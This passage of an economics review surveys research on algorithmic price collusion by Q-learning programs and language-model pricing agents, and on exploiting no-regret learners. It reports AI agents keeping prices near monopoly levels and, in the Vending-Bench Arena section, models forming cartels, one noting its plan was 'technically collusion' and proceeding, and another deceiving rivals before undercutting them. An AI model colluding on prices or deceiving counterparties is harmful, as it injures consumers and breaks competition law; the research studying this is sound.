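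Asker and colleagues also built a version that updated all its estimates in every period by calculating what each price would have earned given the rival's actual price. This program could immediately calculate that a price of 7.9 would have earned 5.9. All 100 runs reached a price of 2.13 after about 105 periods. Even a program given only the rule that a higher price never sells more units set much lower prices than the original version. Adding competitors also lowered prices, and with five firms they rarely settled above the competitive level.

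When Asker and colleagues gave the programs a positive γ and a memory, prices stayed above the competitive level even with full updating, though well below the prices set by programs that updated one price at a time. We would expect this if threats of punishment had some effect. But programs that could not react to past prices also charged more than the competitive level, so punishment does not explain a significant part of the increase.

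In their reply, *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) distinguished genuine from spurious collusion. Collusion is genuine if the threat of punishment keeps prices high, and spurious if the programs are merely missing a chance to earn more. They compared the two ways of experimenting in a market where goods cost 1 and customers pay up to 2.

Programs that started with inflated estimates set high prices even when they had no memory or a γ close to 0. With neutral starting estimates and random experiments, programs without memory almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs with memory also priced competitively when γ was low, but earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit when γ was high enough.

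The two teams disagree about how much random experimentation lowers prices. Asker and colleagues found that it had a limited effect and took a lot of computation. Much of the difference is probably because they kept the inflated estimates when they added experimentation, whereas the 2023 reply replaced those estimates with neutral ones. Both results show that a designer can get high prices at γ = 0 by choosing a poor learning method.

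### Experiments that happen together

Bandit algorithms can also reach high prices. A bandit algorithm learns from experience which action earns the highest reward, usually without tracking what other players did, so it has no way to punish a rival. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied sellers that used one such algorithm, Upper Confidence Bound, which tries an action if its value could plausibly be the highest. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, attribute the high prices in that study to the sellers' algorithms experimenting in step with each other.

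Asker and colleagues write that experimentation can make demand look less sensitive to price than it is. For example, if two cafés test a higher coffee price in the same week, each loses few customers because the other is also more expensive, and each concludes that its customers hardly care about price. If only one café had raised its price, it would have lost many more.

### How joint defection restores cooperation

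Banchio and Mantegazza show that the errors in two Q-learners' estimates become correlated even when the programs experiment independently and at random, because each program's reward depends on both programs' moves. They call this spontaneous coupling.

For example, suppose two programs repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both have γ = 0, a learning rate of 0.1 and no memory of past moves. Each keeps one payoff estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, and chooses the action with the higher estimate except when it experiments. Both have been cooperating for a while when program A tries defecting.

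| Round | A's move | B's move | A's estimates afterwards (cooperate, defect) | B's estimates afterwards (cooperate, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 3.00, 2.80 | 3.00, 2.80 |
| 1 | Defects (experiment) | Cooperates | 3.00, 3.02 | 2.70, 2.80 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 3.00, 2.82 | 2.70, 2.62 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3.00, 2.82 | 2.73, 2.62 |

A's experiment earns 5, which raises its estimate of defecting to just above 3. B earns 0 in the same round, which lowers its estimate of cooperating. Both programs therefore defect in round 2 and earn 1 each. This lowers both programs' estimates of defecting, so they go back to cooperating.

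Neither program gives any weight to the future, and B has no information that A defected. B still appears to retaliate in round 2 and forgive in round 3.

The programs test the two moves under different conditions, so they fail to learn that defecting is always better. They mostly cooperate when the other does too, which earns 3. When one starts to defect regularly, the other soon follows, and defecting then earns 1. Each program therefore compares 3 with 1, although it should compare 5 with 3 when the other cooperates and 1 with 0 when the other defects. The γ = 0 learners that played against their own previous moves, described earlier, made a similar mistake.

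If experiments are rare, the programs cooperate most of the time, with occasional spells of defection. Frequent experiments end this pattern. A program that tries cooperating while its partner defects earns 0, so its estimate of the value of cooperating soon falls too, and it stops returning to cooperation. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) restates the result that coupling vanishes once the rate of experimentation passes a threshold. Coupling also disappears if a program updates both estimates equally fast. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such programs learn to avoid any move that is always worse than another, so they defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

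They also prove that coupling can keep prices high in the market that Asker and colleagues studied. The programs in the 2020 experiment are harder to explain this way, because they had a memory and visibly reacted to each other's prices.

### Do the punishments deter?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) examined those reactions in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market with γ = 0.95, switched off learning, and tested the rules the programs had learned. On average, prices were 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

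The forced undercut gave the same result as before. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the pairs, and the undercut was unprofitable in 946, or 92%. On average, the undercutting algorithm gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 later.

But undercutting once and then returning to the old rule is only one way to cheat. Because the partner's rule was now fixed, the researchers could calculate the best plan against it, accounting for all of the partner's reactions. Switching to this plan raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by 94% at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already following a best plan, and only one pair had both programs doing so.

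A single undercut loses money while a longer plan makes a lot, which is possible because the programs do not act optimally in every situation. In the theory of repeated games, if no one-period departure is profitable in any situation, no longer plan is profitable either. Those situations include ones that arise only after someone cheats, and Calvano and colleagues had already found that their programs very rarely acted optimally in all of them. After an undercut, a second undercut may be profitable, but a program following its learned rule does not make it.

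This also helps explain why the 2020 study found that imperfect play cost the programs only about 0.2% of their profit. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso understand it, that study looked for single-step improvements in the situations the pair normally reached. The new calculation allowed a program to leave those situations and keep cheating.

A second test used a partner that played grim trigger and started with a cooperative price. A patient player that understood this partner would keep its own price high, since the discount factor of 0.95 is well above the critical value. Yet 1,577 of the programs, or 77%, undercut the partner within four periods and then faced permanent punishment. Lack of memory can't explain this, because the researchers stored a handwritten version of grim trigger in a table of exactly the same size as the ones the programs had learned.

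The programs also appeared to punish price rises. When the researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 pairs, as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had found this earlier. In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues accept the finding but point out that grim trigger also punishes price rises, so the collusion could still be genuine. However, they find it puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error.

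The recovery after a punishment also does not show that the programs had learned to forgive. In 914 pairs, the two learned rules led to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 possible situations, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Even pairs of programs with random estimates returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though they took about 14 periods instead of 5.

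In the original study, both programs responded to a small undercut by cutting their prices further before recovering. The study used this to argue against such a mechanical explanation, since a system simply returning to its earlier prices would not be expected to make further cuts. But a lookup table can produce any prices on the way back, so the extra cuts are weak evidence of punishment.

### Partners that have never met

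The last test paired programs from different training runs. Their average price had been 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and it fell to 13%. In 7% of the new pairs, prices were below the competitive level. Prices were no higher when the new partners had learned to charge the same price, so disagreement about the price did not cause the drop.

The 2020 study had tried this with learning switched on. Profits dropped from 85% to about 20% on the study's scale and then partly recovered, in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken. A firm whose program keeps learning could return to high prices after a new competitor arrives, but it would lose real sales while the program adjusted.

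Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also describe work by Eschenbaum and colleagues, who found that programs kept colluding when paired with new partners if each program could see only its own last price. Such a program can't see a rival undercut it, so it can't be punishing the rival for that.

They attribute the results to fading experimentation. As a pair of programs settles into a pattern, it tries fewer combinations of prices, and its estimates for the others remain rough. The programs stop experimenting before they find the profitable ways to cheat. In line with this, increasing the number of available prices from 15 to 200, without more training, reduced the average price from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly level.

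One limit of the study is that the main runs stopped after two million periods and restarted from a random situation every 10,000, instead of continuing until behaviour was stable. When the researchers retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%, and four of the five programs tested undercut the grim-trigger partner. This suggests the findings don't depend on the shorter training, but five pairs is a small sample, and longer training did reduce the gain.

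All the tests also used one demand formula, one value of γ and programs that store their estimates in a table, so they don't show whether neural networks would learn better punishments. A real competitor would not know its rival's exact rule. A punishment that fails to deter a competitor that knows the rule could still deter one that undercuts once, sees its profit fall and gives up.

### The prisoner's dilemma with different discounts

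Pricing rules with 225 entries are hard to interpret. A program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and remembers one round faces only four situations, so researchers can read its strategy directly. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, trained Q-learners on this game and compared them with people.

A player received 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating against a defector. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48, so the critical discount factor against grim trigger was 0.72, 0.40 or 0.08, respectively. The programs' γ ranged from 0.5 to 0.95, and the continuation probability for the people took the same values.

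The table shows people's cooperation rate minus the programs' rate, in percentage points. The first number is for the usual amount of experimentation and the second is for 50 times as much.

| γ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8, 8 | 21, 21 | 42, 45 |
| 0.75 | 19, 19 | 59, 60 | 37, 41 |
| 0.90 | 27, 36 | 41, 60 | 23, 7 |
| 0.95 | 14, 44 | 27, −2 | 28, −4 |

When the programs experimented the usual amount, people cooperated more than they did in all 12 versions, though four of the gaps were not statistically significant. The programs mostly cooperated more as γ and R rose, but they often needed far more patience than the theory requires. At R = 40 and γ = 0.75, well above the critical value of 0.40, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the programs 0.35%.

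The best evidence here that patience matters is that extra experimentation increased cooperation where both γ and R were high, in two cases to slightly above the human level. If cooperation came only from coupled errors, extra experimentation should have reduced it everywhere. It did reduce cooperation where the incentive to cooperate was weaker, from about 40% to 20% at γ = 0.9 and R = 40.

The strategies help explain this pattern. With more experimentation, the most common cooperative strategy was win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round. When both players use it, a defection leads to one round of mutual defection, and then both cooperate again. With R = 40, a defector gains 10 points and loses 15 in the next round, so this punishment deters defection if γ is above 0.67. With R = 32, a defector gains 18 and loses only 7, so the punishment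 doesn't deter defection at any γ. In that version, 92% of the programs that experimented heavily always defected, even at γ = 0.95.

People mainly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Programs that trained with a single partner almost never learned grim trigger. Many learned a strategy called win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two programs using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The strategy makes little sense for a patient player, because a partner could defect every time the player cooperates and collect 50.

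This strategy probably arises much as coupling does. A long run of mutual defection lowers both programs' estimates of the value of defecting until they try cooperating at about the same time, and the reward reinforces the change. With R = 48, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 in training made the programs so much more likely to learn this mistaken strategy that cooperation fell.

When the programs remembered two or three rounds instead of one, average cooperation changed by only about one percentage point. Their strategies changed more when they rotated among partners in larger groups. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy, although people still cooperated more than the programs did.

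This makes the result of the re-pairing test harder to interpret. The pricing programs that failed with new partners had each trained with only one partner, so they had little chance to learn a punishment that works on anyone else. Programs trained against many competitors might do better, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did not test this.

### What each side can still claim

One argument that patience explains the high prices is that γ and memory matter a great deal when programs experiment at random and start from neutral estimates, whereas spurious collusion should not depend on either. But in Q-learning, γ affects both the weight on later profits and how strongly new results change the estimates. By a formula in the 2020 study, the relative weight of new information is roughly the learning rate multiplied by (1−γ). With a learning rate of 0.15, this weight is 0.0075 at γ = 0.95 and 0.0975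 at γ = 0.35, which is 13 times as high.

Profits may therefore have fallen partly because the less patient programs learned differently. A cleaner experiment would lower the learning rate as γ falls, so that this weight stays the same. If profits still collapsed near the critical discount factor, there would be a much stronger case that the programs collude because they are patient.

Researchers still use the punishment explanation, but more cautiously. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) base a remedy on the modelling assumption that colluding Q-learners follow a punishment scheme. They say nobody has formally established this assumption. Their remedy penalises programs for reacting to a rival's defection, and it greatly reduced collusion. But it also steered the programs towards competitive prices in another way, so its success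 doesn't prove that punishment had been keeping prices high.

Pricing programs can reach high prices without patience or memory, which supports the learning explanation, but the result depends on the program's design. At γ = 0, high prices arose only when the program learned solely from the action it had just taken and either started with inflated estimates or experimented rarely. Asker and colleagues expect real pricing software to use more information. Calvano and colleagues argued in 2020 that firms would quickly discard programs that optimise badly. That is less certain when both firms' programs make the same mistake, because each firm then earns more than it would under competition and may see no reason to replace its program.

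According to Asker and colleagues, Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose by up to 38% after stations apparently adopted pricing algorithms. But sales data from real markets usually can't show why prices rose, so they can't easily settle the question.

The most plausible answer for Q-learners in the standard pricing experiment is that a high γ helps them reach high prices but does not make them behave like the patient players in the theory. A patient player would have found the plan that gained 17.5% and would not have provoked a partner that punishes forever. The price is very weak evidence about the discount factor, because programs with γ = 0 and γ = 0.95 can both end up charging far more than the competitive level. To tell such programs apart, a competition authority would need to run them, preferably against partners they had not encountered before.

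## Does telling a language model to value long-run profit make it collude?

An operator can give a price-setting language model a time horizon by writing "maximise profit in the long run" in its prompt. In the best-known test of the effect of such prompts, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.

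Each run lasted 300 periods. Every price came from a separate call to the model, and nothing carried over between calls except through the prompt. The prompt gave the unit cost, the most any customer would pay, and both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, along with the agent's own sales and profit. It also included two files, one for plans and one for insights, which the model rewrote every period for use in the next call. The prompt did not include the demand formula, and the agents could not communicate.

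The researchers compared two prompts, P1 and P2. Both made the user's long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore many pricing strategies. P1 added only that the agent should do nothing that undermines profitability. P2 suggested risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Over the last 50 periods, P2 agents charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. P1 agents charged significantly more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their combined profits were close to the monopoly level. When asked whether undercutting a competitor increases sales volume, P1 agents said yes 20 times out of 20, so the hint about lower prices did not give P2 agents any new knowledge.

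Wording mattered even more in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its bid. Competition should push bids up to the full value and leave no profit. Agents earned 0.6% of the item's value per auction when their prompt mentioned that higher bids win more often, and 11.5% when it mentioned that lower bids cost less. If both had bid almost nothing and won half the time, each would have earned 50%.

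### Do the agents fear a price war?

Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and had it set a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new price was 0.039 higher on average. Erasing the insights can't explain the rise, because sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038. Both effects are real but small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

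Actual retaliation was mild. In the P1 runs, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of about 0.01 in the agent's next price. If the rival kept its price down, the agent's cut would grow to about 0.02. By the market's demand formula, a firm that lowered its price from 1.80 to 1.70 and kept it there would still earn about 6% more. Agents may respond more strongly to large cuts than this average suggests, but a well-informed competitor would have had little reason to fear retaliation for small ones.

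### A horizon that comes from the prompt

GPT-4 could price this way without a long-range goal of its own. Each call ended after producing one price, and the model's later training had rewarded responses that people liked. The prompt contained the instruction to pursue the user's profit over a long period, and the price history and notes carried information from one call to the next. A series of short calls can act like one patient seller if each call follows the same instruction.

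It is easy to confuse three instructions here:

- "Maximise long-run profit" says how much later payoffs count. P1 and P2 both contain it, so it can't explain why their prices differ.
- "Avoid price wars" is a strategy, and it makes sense only if rivals will retaliate. Neither prompt contains it. The model added it in its own notes.
- "Explore" concerns how the agent learns. A seller with no interest in next year's profit might still try several prices to find out which earns most today.

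An operator who asks only for long-run profit may therefore also get an agent that avoids price wars. But every run of the main experiment included the long-run instruction, so the experiment can't show how much that instruction raised prices.

### Changing the stated discount factor

Fish and colleagues later changed P2 to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Prices barely moved, averaging 1.685 instead of 1.689, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future made the model think about it more. A simpler explanation is that the new sentence gave even a perfectly rational agent no reason to stop colluding. Every seller with a discount factor below 1 prefers profit sooner, and in this market a discount factor of about 0.4 is enough to sustain the monopoly price under grim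 trigger.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, instead stated the discount factor, δ, as a number in the prompt. Their agents maximised discounted profit with a δ of 0.95 or 0, in a market with the same demand formula. The main experiments ran a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ten times per condition, and a smaller set ran GPT-5-mini five times per condition.

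| Stated discount factors | Average price, DeepSeek-R1 | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.95 | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One 0.95, one 0 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both 0 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Both 0.95, but one can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |

This is the best evidence that a stated horizon can cause high prices, because the prompts in the first three rows differ only in δ. The DeepSeek agents priced almost exactly at the competitive level when both had a δ of 0.

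GPT-5-mini's patient agents moved prices in the right direction but much too far. At 2.31, each earns only about 8% more than it would under ordinary competition, because so many customers stop buying. The impatient agents priced too low. Against a rival charging 1.05, a seller that cares only about this period's profit could more than triple it by charging about 1.33. GPT-5-mini seems to have associated patience with high prices and impatience with low ones, without working out which price would serve either aim.

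Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion breaks down as sellers are added. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient DeepSeek agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. These figures all use the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Measured against those prices, the agents charged about 46%, 23% and 16% above the competitive level. Adding a fourth and fifth seller did weaken collusion, but even five agents, whose prices never settled, charged well above the competitive level.

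### Which models, and what they can see

The tendency has persisted across several generations of models. Fish and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, given the P1 prompt, charged 1.79 on average in early 2026. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a pilot that used P1 with the newer GPT-6-Luna, in which three of five markets settled in a band around the monopoly price and the other two stayed above it. When the researchers replaced one firm in each of the three settled markets with a new agent, prices rose because the new agents opened near the price ceiling mentioned in their prompt.

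Other models have priced competitively under the same instruction. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 still led to higher prices than P2, but only about 5% of P1 runs ended above the monopoly price, and the average P2 price was below the competitive level.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Four firms, run by models prompted to maximise long-run profit, competed for 200 periods. In the table, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, which correspond to prices of 1.33 and 2.05. The last two columns also include markets that mixed models.

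| Model | Profit | Average price | Cut its price after a rival's late undercut | Periods in which its notes mentioned a price war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 | 18% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 | 22% | 26% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 | 31% | 53% |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 | 30% | 4% |

GPT-5 nano's low profit doesn't mean that it competed. Its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that it lost its customers.

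Mixing models had no consistent effect. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude firms got 92% of the way to monopoly profit, while markets with one firm of each kind got 2% of the way. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep its price high and the other models priced slightly below it, so DeepSeek and Claude firms earned more than Gemini firms.

The information an agent sees can matter as much as the model it runs on. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheaper firm wins every customer. Agents that set a price each period after reading the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high. When agents instead saw summaries of past results and updated a mix of prices only every 25 or 50 periods, their prices moved close to the competitive level when they played each other.

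To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the gentler market that Fish and colleagues had used. Whether the model named one price or a mix of prices made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history lowered prices most. The agents discussed the rival's behaviour in 96% to 99% of their notes when they saw full histories and the rival's prices, compared with 3% to 6% when the history was summarised and the rival's prices were hidden. Bichler and colleagues conclude that high prices "do not follow from long-run optimization alone". PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also maximises cumulative reward, usually ended up near the competitive price in the harsher market.

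### Vending machines with email

The AI testing company Andon Labs runs a looser experiment called Vending-Bench Arena. Several models each manage a simulated vending machine at the same location and try to make as much money as they can. In the July 2026 version, they competed for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). They could therefore agree explicitly to collude, whereas the agents in the pricing experiments could only watch each other's prices.

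Such agreements are common. Futurism reported an early case in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes five runs in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion. Fable 5 noted that its plan was "technically collusion" and went ahead. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did.

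The models also broke their agreements. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. The cut gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance at everyone else's customers. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The same models, given the goal of making money over a year, both formed cartels and cheated on them, but the Arena had too few runs and too many things happening at once to show how much that goal contributed to either.

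### Foresight or familiar advice?

A language model might keep its price high because it predicts that a rival would retaliate against a cut, or because the business books and websites in its training text often warn about price wars. Fish and colleagues leave open what in the training text leads models to keep prices high, and Keppo and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether their agents reason or retrieve learned patterns.

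Some behaviour looks like foresight. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, a DeepSeek agent that could not see its rival's prices kept its own price at about 1.60. The rival identified this price as fixed and settled just below it, at 1.55. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, an agent faced a simple program that raised its price whenever it made a sale and lowered it whenever it didn't. The agent matched the program's price exactly from the third period on. Both kept making sales, so the price rose to the ceiling by period 21.

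Other results are better explained by habit. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini firm opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude firm at exactly 2.50, whoever their competitors were. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets then stayed at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half the competitive profit, and the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Once prices had settled, Gemini and Claude firms responded to only about one undercut in five, so a rival could usually have undercut them without provoking a response. DeepSeek Flash wrote the most about price wars and also had the lowest prices. Bichler and colleagues observed an agent that kept its price high for about 200 periods while a fast-learning rival priced just below it and took most of the profit.

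The most likely explanation is that familiar advice leads models to start with a high price and be reluctant to cut it, and that more capable models, or models with time to reason, adjust this behavior to the rival they face. Lee's agents had almost no chance to reason, so their habits may be weak evidence of how stronger systems behave. But GPT-5-mini did reason, and it still set prices above the monopoly level.

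A cleaner test would keep the instruction but remove the threat of retaliation. The prompt could still ask for long-run profit but add that the rival has committed to charging 1.80 for the next 50 periods. Undercutting is then the best choice at any discount factor. An agent that had kept its price high to avoid retaliation should cut it at once, while one that repeats advice about price wars would stay near 1.80.

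Researchers could also state discount factors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, on both sides of the critical value of about 0.4. An agent that weighs a price war against the gain from undercutting should change its behaviour somewhere in that range, though not necessarily at exactly 0.4, since its rival's response is uncertain. An agent that merely associates patience with high prices would probably raise its price a little at each step. Both tests would need unfamiliar costs and demand, because economists have published so many papers on this market that the monopoly price may be in a model's training data.

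## Can a patient player exploit an agent that minimises regret?

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by choosing the best single action in every round. If an agent earned 5 points over ten rounds and the best single action would have earned 6, its regret is 1 point, or 0.1 per round. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the other players do. It needs no model of its opponent, which makes it a common choice for repeated bidding and pricing. But a patient opponent that knows how the algorithm learns can train it to make choices that suit the opponent.

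### How the learner works

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a standard example, the multiplicative-weights update. It assigns each action a weight that grows with the payoff the action would have earned so far. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = (1+ε)^U(a) / (sum of (1+ε)^U over all actions),

where U(a) is the total that action a would have earned and ε is the learning rate. With ε = 0.1 and two actions whose totals are 55 and 45, the learner picks the better one 72% of the time. Once the totals reach 275 and 225, it does so 99% of the time. With a well-chosen ε, the regret per round over n rounds with k actions is at most 2√(ln k / n), which is about 0.017 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

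Multiplicative weights is also "mean-based", meaning that it almost never picks an action whose average past payoff is clearly below the best one's.

A no-regret learner gives points in the first and last rounds equal weight, so it isn't impatient. It is short-sighted only in that it doesn't foresee how its opponent will respond to its moves. The regret calculation holds the opponent's past moves fixed, even though different play would have drawn different moves. Suppose a learner cooperates with tit-for-tat for 100 rounds, with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and earns 300 points. Constant defection would have earned 500 against the same 100 cooperative moves, so the learner's regret is 200. But tit-for-tat would have retaliated, and constant defection would have earned 104. A no-regret learner therefore ends up defecting against a partner with whom a patient, far-sighted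 player would cooperate.

### Teaching a follower

In the following game, a leader picks U or D and a follower picks L or R at the same time. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader always gets one point more from U than from D. In a single round the leader therefore plays U, the follower's best reply is L, and each gets 1 point. The leader would prefer the follower to play R, but the follower gets points from R only when the leader plays D.

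If the leader plays D at random in 55% of rounds, R earns the follower an average of 0.55 a round and L earns 0.45, so a no-regret follower learns to play R. The leader then averages 0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 2 = 2.45 points. As the leader lowers the share of D towards 50%, its average approaches 2.5 and the follower's approaches 0.5, half of what the follower gets in one-shot play.

The leader needs patience because playing D earns it one point less than U would in that round. Suppose the follower always picks the action with the higher past total, and the leader has already played U for 100 rounds, so that L is 100 points ahead. The leader has to play D for about 100 rounds, earning nothing, before the follower switches to R. The leader can then average 2.5 points a round by alternating between U and D. If it instead keeps playing U, it earns 1 point a round forever. Teaching the follower is worthwhile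 when 2.5δ¹⁰⁰ ≥ 1, which requires a δ of at least 0.991. If the leader has played U for 1,000 rounds, δ must be at least 0.9991, so a long record protects the follower from all but very patient leaders.

### How much can the leader take?

The commitment payoff, or Stackelberg value, is the most the leader could earn by publicly committing to a mix of moves and letting the follower choose its best reply. In the game above, it is 2.5. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves when a leader can reach or exceed this payoff in a long game without discounting.

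| Situation | What the leader can average |
|---|---|
| Any no-regret learner, if none of its actions is weakly dominated | At least almost the commitment payoff |
| The two players' payoffs always add up to the same number | No more than the commitment payoff |
| The learner has only two actions | No more than the commitment payoff |
| The learner also has no swap regret | No more than the commitment payoff |
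| A mean-based learner with three or more actions | More than the commitment payoff in some games |

An action is weakly dominated if some other action, or mix of actions, does at least as well against every move. The follower in the first game has only two actions, so no leader can average more than 2.5 against it in the long run.

Deng and colleagues show how a leader can do better when the learner has three actions. The table gives a version of their game in which the commitment payoff is 0.

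| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner again picks the action with the highest past total. In the first half it plays Left, and the totals reach 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. After the leader switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead in about five rounds and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn the learner a point every round, but its total doesn't catch up until the end. The leader collects 2 points a round for about 495 rounds, or 0.99 a round over the whole game.

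The learner finishes with about 0 points. That is also what the best fixed action would have earned, so it has no regret.

Swap regret is a stricter measure because it also counts what the learner would have gained by replacing one action with another in every round where it used the first. Replacing Right with Middle would have gained about 495 points here, so the learner's swap regret is large. Hartline explains that a no-swap-regret learner keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it played each action. Soon after moving to Right, it would find that Middle was better in those rounds, and the leader's plan would fail.

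Even so, a no-swap-regret follower in the first game would learn to play R and earn about 0.5. Avoiding swap regret limits the leader to the commitment payoff, but the leader can still get that much. The protection can also take effect slowly, and games with private information or several stages require stronger conditions. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) proposes such a condition, profile swap regret, and shows that it prevents manipulation in a wider class of games.

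The leader also has to know which strategy to play. According to *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025), a leader that has to find this strategy during play cannot always do so against a general no-regret learner, though it can if it knows more about the learner's algorithm. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which this search takes exponentially many rounds against a mean-based learner, but far fewer against a no-swap-regret one. So although a mean-based learner is more exploitable in theory, it can be harder to find out how to exploit it. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) also shows that a leader facing two or more learners may earn less than the commitment payoff.

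### Free now, expensive later

The best-known case of exploitation is a seller facing an automated bidder. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it changes at random. In the paper's example, the value is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The average value is 1/2, but a seller who charges a fixed price can earn at most 1/4 per round.

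The seller instead lets the buyer bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item. A bid of 1 costs nothing in the first half of the game and 1 in the second. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value. When its value is 1/2, bidding 1 gains half a point a round in the first half and loses half a point a round in the second, so the total gain from bidding 1 stays positive until the end and the buyer keeps overpaying. When its value is 1/4, it stops bidding 1 two-thirds of the way through the game. The seller's average revenue is 1/3 a round.

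With a more elaborate menu of bids, the seller can collect almost the full 1/2, leaving the buyer with almost nothing. Braverman and colleagues prove that this works against any mean-based buyer, and that the seller doesn't need to know how often each value occurs. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several buyers.

The full trick works only if the buyer will bid more than the item is worth to it. If the buyer never overbids, the seller cannot always take everything but can still beat the best fixed price, earning 7/24 a round in the example. A better algorithm ensures that the buyer also has no regret about not bidding as it does when its value is lower, and the seller can then earn no more than it would with the best fixed price.

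The roles can also be reversed, with a learning seller and a strategic buyer. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) proves that a seller can guarantee no regret only if the buyer discounts the future heavily enough. A patient buyer can turn down good offers to make the seller think demand is weak. Suppose the item is worth 1 to the buyer, the price is 0.8, and ten refusals would lower it to 0.4 for good. Refusing is worthwhile if 0.6δ¹⁰ ≥ 0.2, which means δ must be at least about 0.90.

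### High prices without threats

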